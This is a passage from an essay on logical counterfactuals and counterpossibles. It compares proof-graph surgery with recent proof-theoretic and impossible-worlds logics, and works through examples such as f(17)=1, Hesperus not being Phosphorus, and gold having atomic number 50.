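The definition determines what follows from F(C). But people ask what would follow from a single proposition, such as f(17) = 1, and *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* doesn't give a way to find a suitable C and F for that proposition. Bunthut reports being stuck at this step.

The target e has to be a theorem, because if e has no proofs, the empty set is a minimal cut, and the surgery changes nothing and returns what is actually true. To find out whether g would return 11, we therefore take "g does not return 11" as the target and check whether the surgery proves its negation. We also have to enter the supposition through its negation. To suppose that f(17) is 1, we need "f(17) is not 1" in the cut, so that F can negate it. Negating "f(17) = 2" would imply only that f(17) is something other than 2.

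But "f(17) is not 1" can't be the whole cut, because g's output also follows from 17 − 5 − 5 − 5 = 2 and the code of g. To block that proof too, we could change either the subtraction or a later step in the calculation of g's output. The choice hardly matters if g is the only program we care about.

The choice of cut matters for h, which works by subtraction. Suppose C contains "f(17) is not 1" and "17 − 5 − 5 − 5 = 2", along with all their variants, and the modified graph keeps the theorem that f and h always agree. If F negates both statements, h returns 1. If F negates only the first, h returns 1 by the theorem and 2 by subtraction, so there is no answer. Cutting through the theorem instead could leave h at 2. The definition accepts any of these cuts that is minimal, and the English phrase "if f(17) were 1" doesn't determine which one we mean.

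Each target also has its own cut. A cut for "g does not return 11" may leave proofs of "h does not return 1" intact, so we can't always answer both questions with the same surgery. If we use different cuts, we are making different suppositions, and it may not be safe to combine the answers.

*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* suggests three ways to continue: finding out which choices of C and F give an answer at all, using the decision problem at hand to narrow them down further, and proving that all the remaining choices agree. Bunthut accepts that this may require information about the context, because the supposed proposition alone might not determine a unique answer.

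The toy graph shows that consistency alone isn't enough to define the counterfactual. Suppose q is false and we accept only consistent assignments. The assignment that keeps s is contradictory, so the only one left also negates s and makes r false. A causal graph with the equation r = q or s would make r true. Requiring every remaining assignment to agree doesn't help, because only one remains.

The LessWrong post *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* gives a simpler example of the missing information. You guess heads and a coin lands tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But if we hold fixed the fact that your guess was wrong, the coin would have landed heads. This second answer is silly for a real coin because we know that guesses don't affect it. Neither probabilities for mathematical sentences nor a list of logical equivalences contains that kind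 of knowledge. The post looks for a "thin" notion of counterfactual that would allow both choices of what to hold fixed.

Even causal models need information that we can't always observe. *What is a Counterfactual*, a later post by Darmani, describes a game in which a player wins if her guess is within 1 of a die roll. Mary guesses 2 and loses, so the die shows 4, 5 or 6. If she had guessed 4, she would have won with a 4 or a 5, so her chance would have been 2/3. But if the dealer rolls with a different hand for different guesses, a guess of 4 would have led to a new roll, and her chance would have been 1/2. We can't find out which kind of dealer we have by watching the game, even if we can make Mary guess any number we like, because both produce the same frequencies.

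Someone who knows the dealer can settle the question. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*, by Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, presents a programming language that computes causal counterfactuals with an operator similar to Pearl's "do". The programmer supplies the model that determines what stays the same. A proof graph for f, g and h would need an equivalent instruction, such as "change the output of f, keep subtraction, and treat h as a separate program". With that instruction, choosing C and F becomes a technical problem, though the definition would still need to be changed so that it doesn't forbid steps it needs.

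## Logics for impossible suppositions, 2022 to 2026

Logicians have recently written rules for the conditional itself, rather than removing steps from a graph of proofs. These rules are precise enough that a program can check whether an inference from an impossible supposition follows them.

### What classical logic can keep

Vacuism, the view that every counterpossible is true, follows from classical logic and one further principle. Suppose that A is impossible:

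1. "Not A" is necessary.
2. "Not A" implies the material conditional "if A then B", so that conditional is also necessary, whatever B is.
3. If the material conditional is necessary, then B would be the case if A were.

The first two steps are ordinary classical reasoning about necessity. Someone who wants some counterpossibles to be false can therefore keep classical logic, but must restrict step 3 to possible antecedents. In *Classical Counterpossibles* (2022), Rohan French, Patrick Girard and David Ripley examine how far one can reject vacuism without giving up classical logic.

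The restriction gives up less than it may seem to. French proved in 2024 that every theorem of a vacuist's logic becomes a theorem of a non-vacuist's logic under a suitable translation. The translation presumably replaces A > B with "if A is possible, then A > B". The vacuist's claim that every counterpossible is true then becomes "if A is impossible, then if A is possible, A > B", which both sides accept. Huang and Wen, who describe French's result, print the translation of A > B as "if A is possible, then B", but this would turn A > A into "if A is possible, then A", which is not a theorem.

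This result compares patterns of inference. If A is "f(17) = 1", the translated conditional is true for every B, but the theorem does not determine which of the original conditionals are true.

### Three ways to make an assumption

Więckowski's *Counterfactual Assumptions and Counterfactual Implications* (2024) analyzes counterfactuals using only proofs, without worlds. It uses natural deduction, where we prove "if A then B" by assuming A, deriving B and then discharging the assumption, so that the conclusion no longer depends on it. Więckowski's innovation is to make the rules depend on whether A is already an established fact.

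A separate reference system determines the facts. It gives every name and predicate a list of simple sentences. For example, we can derive "Hesperus is a planet" if it is on both the list for "Hesperus" and the list for "is a planet". Ordinary rules then build more complex sentences. A sentence becomes a fact once someone has constructed a canonical derivation of it, meaning a derivation whose last step introduces a sentence of that form.

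| Mode of assuming A | Condition |
|---|---|
| Factual | someone has established A |
| Counterfactual | nobody has established A |
| Independent | none |

Factual assumptions lead to conditionals of the form "since A is the case, B is the case", and counterfactual assumptions lead to "if A were the case, B would be the case". Any false sentence can be assumed counterfactually, and so can a true sentence that nobody has proved. We can therefore assume f(17) = 1 even after working out that f(17) = 2. The epistemic criterion ruled out this assumption for anyone who could do the division.

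The mode also restricts what we can do with an assumption. No derivation may assume the same sentence in two modes. To apply a counterfactual conditional, we need a derivation of its antecedent that depends on at least one counterfactual assumption. We also can't apply one counterfactual conditional directly to the result of another, because chaining counterfactuals isn't always valid. *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski, 2025) illustrates this with a well-known example about J. Edgar Hoover, the anti-communist director of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a Communist, and if he had been a Communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor.

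We also have to use every assumption that we discharge. Otherwise, having derived B, we could conclude that B would be true if A were true, even when A is unrelated to B. The 2025 article adds "and" and "or" to the system, which creates a way around this rule. We could combine B with A to get "B and A", then extract B again, so that B would formally depend on A even though we didn't need A to derive it. A further restriction therefore blocks counterfactual conclusions that depend on a conjunction with a discarded half, and a similar restriction covers "or".

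### If Hesperus were not Phosphorus

Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus. Many philosophers think that true identities are necessary, which would make it impossible for Hesperus not to be Phosphorus. Więckowski uses his system to derive this conditional:

If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Hesperus.

Let a be Hesperus and b be Phosphorus. The example has only one predicate, F, and its lists let us derive both Fa and Fb. To prove that a = b, we have to derive Fb from Fa and Fa from Fb.

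1. Assume in the counterfactual mode that a is not b. Nobody has established this, so the assumption meets the condition.
2. Assume that a = a, in order to refute it.
3. Assume Fa. Since a = a, infer Fa again.
4. From Fa, recover the list for F. Combine it with the list for b to derive Fb.
5. Derive Fa from Fb in the same way. Therefore a = b.
6. This contradicts step 1.
7. Conclude that a is not a, and discharge step 2.
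8. Discharge step 1. If a were not b, a would not be a.

Step 3 seems pointless, but without it the derivation would discharge a = a without having used it.

Więckowski accepts the conclusion as true. He also accepts "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus", which follows in one step from its own antecedent. He notes that this brings him closer to the vacuists, although he accepts these conditionals because they can be derived, not because their antecedents hold in no possible world. He identifies the meaning of a sentence with its canonical derivations, so for him the two conditionals differ in meaning.

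Some conditionals about the planets do fail. We can't assume in the counterfactual mode that Hesperus is Hesperus, because we can prove it without any lists. So we can't derive "if Hesperus were Hesperus, Hesperus would be Phosphorus" by supposing its antecedent.

But because his system includes the explosion rule, step 6 has a consequence that he doesn't discuss. We can leave out steps 2, 3 and 7, derive a = b from the lists, contradict step 1, and infer any sentence B. Since we have used the assumption in step 1, we can discharge it and conclude that B would be the case if Hesperus were not Phosphorus. None of the restrictions prevents this. He mentions a minimal version of the system without the explosion rule, which would block this derivation.

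The same thing happens with f(17). Neither version of the system contains arithmetic, so we have to treat "f(17) = 1", "f(17) = 2" and "g returns 11" as simple sentences and supply the connections between them as premises. Given the premise "if f(17) = 1, then g returns 11", we can assume f(17) = 1 in the counterfactual mode and conclude that g would return 11. But if we add the premise that f(17) can't be both 1 and 2, the assumption contradicts the established fact that f(17) = 2, and it follows that g would return 900.

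The rules therefore control how we may assume f(17) = 1, but they let us combine that assumption with the fact that refutes it. Bunthut's cut was meant to bar such steps. A system that Richmond Thomason published in 1970, which Więckowski cites as a forerunner, also restricts them, using special rules that determine which parts of our knowledge we can carry into a counterfactual derivation. For f(17), we would still have to decide which parts of arithmetic to carry over.

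### Derivations without detours

A derivation contains a detour if it introduces a connective and then immediately eliminates it. For example, suppose we derive B from the assumption A, conclude "if A then B", derive A separately, and use the conditional to get B. We can remove this detour by replacing the assumption A with the derivation of A and continuing straight to B. Normalisation means we can remove every detour in this way.

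This is harder to prove when assumptions have modes, because removing a detour might break one of the restrictions. Więckowski goes through all the combinations of rules and shows that it never does. His system has 18 introduction and elimination rules for the connectives with modes, and there are nine kinds of detour, so his formula for the minimum number of cases gives 18² × 9 = 2,916.

The benefit is the subformula property, which means that every formula in a derivation without detours is part of the conclusion or of one of the assumptions. We never need a lemma about something else, so the search for a proof is much smaller. To test whether a sentence is a theorem, we work upwards from it, ignoring the restrictions, and then check the result against them. If we can't complete a derivation, or if it violates a restriction, the sentence is not a theorem.

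Neither guarantee blocks the conclusion that g would return 900. The explosion step goes directly to the conclusion, so it introduces no foreign formula and creates no detour. The test for theorems works only because the systems are weak. No program can decide which sentences Peano arithmetic proves, so a version of these systems that contained Peano arithmetic could not have such a test.

### Normal and anti-logical worlds

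Huang and Wen return to impossible worlds but divide them into two kinds. They object that earlier systems treat "water is not H₂O" like an outright contradiction. Philosophers usually regard water's chemical composition as metaphysically necessary, meaning that it could not have been different, but someone who imagines otherwise can still reason logically.

Their system, Stratified Counterpossible Logic or SCP, has these parts:

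- A set N of normal worlds, where classical logic holds. Some of them violate metaphysical necessities.
- A set I of anti-logical worlds, where a model assigns truth values directly to every sentence, however complex, as Berto and colleagues did.
- A relation R_M, which links each normal world to the worlds that are metaphysically possible from it.
- A relation R_L, which links each normal world to the worlds that are logically possible from it. These include all the metaphysically possible ones.
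- A selection function, which takes a normal world and an antecedent A and returns a set of worlds. (Huang and Wen call this function f.)

At a normal world, A > B is true if B is true at every selected world. A must be true at all of them, and the other conditions depend on what kind of supposition A is:

| Antecedent | Where the selected worlds lie | What the conditional preserves |
|---|---|---|
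| Metaphysically possible: "I missed the bus" | among the metaphysically possible worlds | metaphysical necessities and classical logic |
| Only logically possible: "water is XYZ" | anywhere in N | classical logic |
| Logically impossible: "Hobbes squared the circle" | in I | only the antecedent itself |

If I had missed the bus, water would still be H₂O. If water were XYZ, it might not be H₂O, but "and", "or" and "not" would work as usual.

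Huang and Wen prove that SCP is sound and complete, meaning that its rules derive exactly the inferences that hold in all its models. They also prove that every invalid formula fails in some finite model. The system is therefore decidable, because a program can search for a derivation of a formula and a finite countermodel at the same time, and one of the searches will succeed.

They say that the principle "whatever is metaphysically necessary is true" need not be logically necessary. This conflicts with their own system, in which the principle is an axiom and a rule makes every theorem logically necessary. They probably mean that a metaphysically necessary sentence need not be logically necessary, which is correct and is all the system needs.

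### Gold with atomic number 50

Huang and Wen give the example "if gold had atomic number 50, gold would still be a metal". They take gold's actual atomic number, 79, to be part of its essence, so the antecedent is false at every metaphysically possible world. The selection function therefore has to select metaphysically impossible worlds. These worlds are still normal, because the antecedent involves no logical contradiction.

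Suppose we accept that if gold had atomic number 50, which is actually tin's number, every element with that number would still be a metal. Classical logic holds at the selected worlds, so we can combine this with the antecedent and infer that gold would be a metal. If the selected worlds were anti-logical, both premises could be true there while the conclusion was false.

However, SCP doesn't require us to accept the premise about other elements. We can build a model with two normal worlds, the actual one and one where gold has atomic number 50 and is not a metal. If the selection function picks the second world, "gold would still be a metal" is false. The model satisfies all the conditions, because chemistry is not part of logic. If we make gold a metal in that world instead, the conditional is true. Huang and Wen's system therefore preserves the inference from the premise to the conclusion,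 but the person building the model has to supply the premise.

### The extended system

In some models of SCP, the selection function returns no worlds for an antecedent A. A > B is then true for every B, which brings back vacuism. Huang and Wen therefore propose a stronger system, SCP1, in which the function always returns at least one world.

SCP1 also links every normal world to every other by R_L. In SCP, normal worlds can form separate clusters, and the function that interprets conditionals can select a world in a different cluster from the starting world. To show this, Huang and Wen give an example with two normal worlds, in which A is true at the starting world. But A is then metaphysically possible there, so their own conditions prevent the function from selecting a world in the other cluster.

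The difficulty is real, though, and a third world shows it:

| Normal world | A | B | Relation to w |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | false | true | starting world |
| u | true | true | logically but not metaphysically possible from w |
| v | true | false | neither |

At w, A is logically possible and B is logically necessary. SCP still allows the selection function to pick v, which makes A > B false. In SCP1, v would be logically possible from w, so B would not be logically necessary.

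Two more axioms describe the difference between the systems. If A is logically possible, then A > not-A is false. If A is logically possible and B is logically necessary, then A > B is true. Huang and Wen prove that SCP1 is also sound, complete and decidable.

Both axioms apply only when A is logically possible, so they don't help with Hobbes and the circle. Huang and Wen say that SCP1 can make it false that sick children would have been cured if he had succeeded. SCP1 allows this result but doesn't require it. If the function selects Stalnaker's absurd world, where every sentence is true, for every logically impossible antecedent, it always returns a world, as SCP1 requires, and all these conditionals are still true. The stronger system is therefore compatible with the vacuist's answers.

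### Which layer f(17) = 1 belongs to

To use either system for f(17) = 1, we first have to decide what kind of impossibility it is. The formal language has no numbers, so it represents f(17) = 1 by a single letter, which propositional logic doesn't make false. Huang and Wen class squaring the circle as logically impossible, which suggests putting false arithmetic in the anti-logical layer too. But proving that the circle can't be squared takes a good deal of mathematics, and one could also treat mathematical facts as we treat the atomic number of gold, rather than as truths of logic.

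| | f(17) = 1 is logically possible | f(17) = 1 is logically impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Selected worlds | normal | anti-logical |
| Must 1 + 10 = 11 stay true? | no | no |
| If it does, and the code of g stays the same, must g return 11? | yes | no |
| Must h still return 2? | no | no |

The middle column assumes that the logic includes the usual rules for equations. It is closer to how we reason about g, but a normal world where f(17) = 1 has to lack the definition of f or part of the arithmetic of 17, and SCP doesn't specify which. SCP also doesn't specify whether that world keeps the subtractions in h or the theorem that f and h agree.

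Putting f(17) = 1 in the anti-logical layer avoids this choice but gives up the inference about g. Huang and Wen suggest that later work could divide that layer further, for example with paraconsistent logics, which reject explosion. A world could then contain both f(17) = 1 and f(17) = 2 and still obey many logical rules.

But even without explosion, arithmetic can spread the contradiction. If f(17) is both 1 and 2, then 1 = 2, which makes all numbers equal. So if g returns 11, it also returns 900. To prevent this, a paraconsistent logic would have to restrict ordinary reasoning about equations as well, or part of arithmetic would have to fail in that world.
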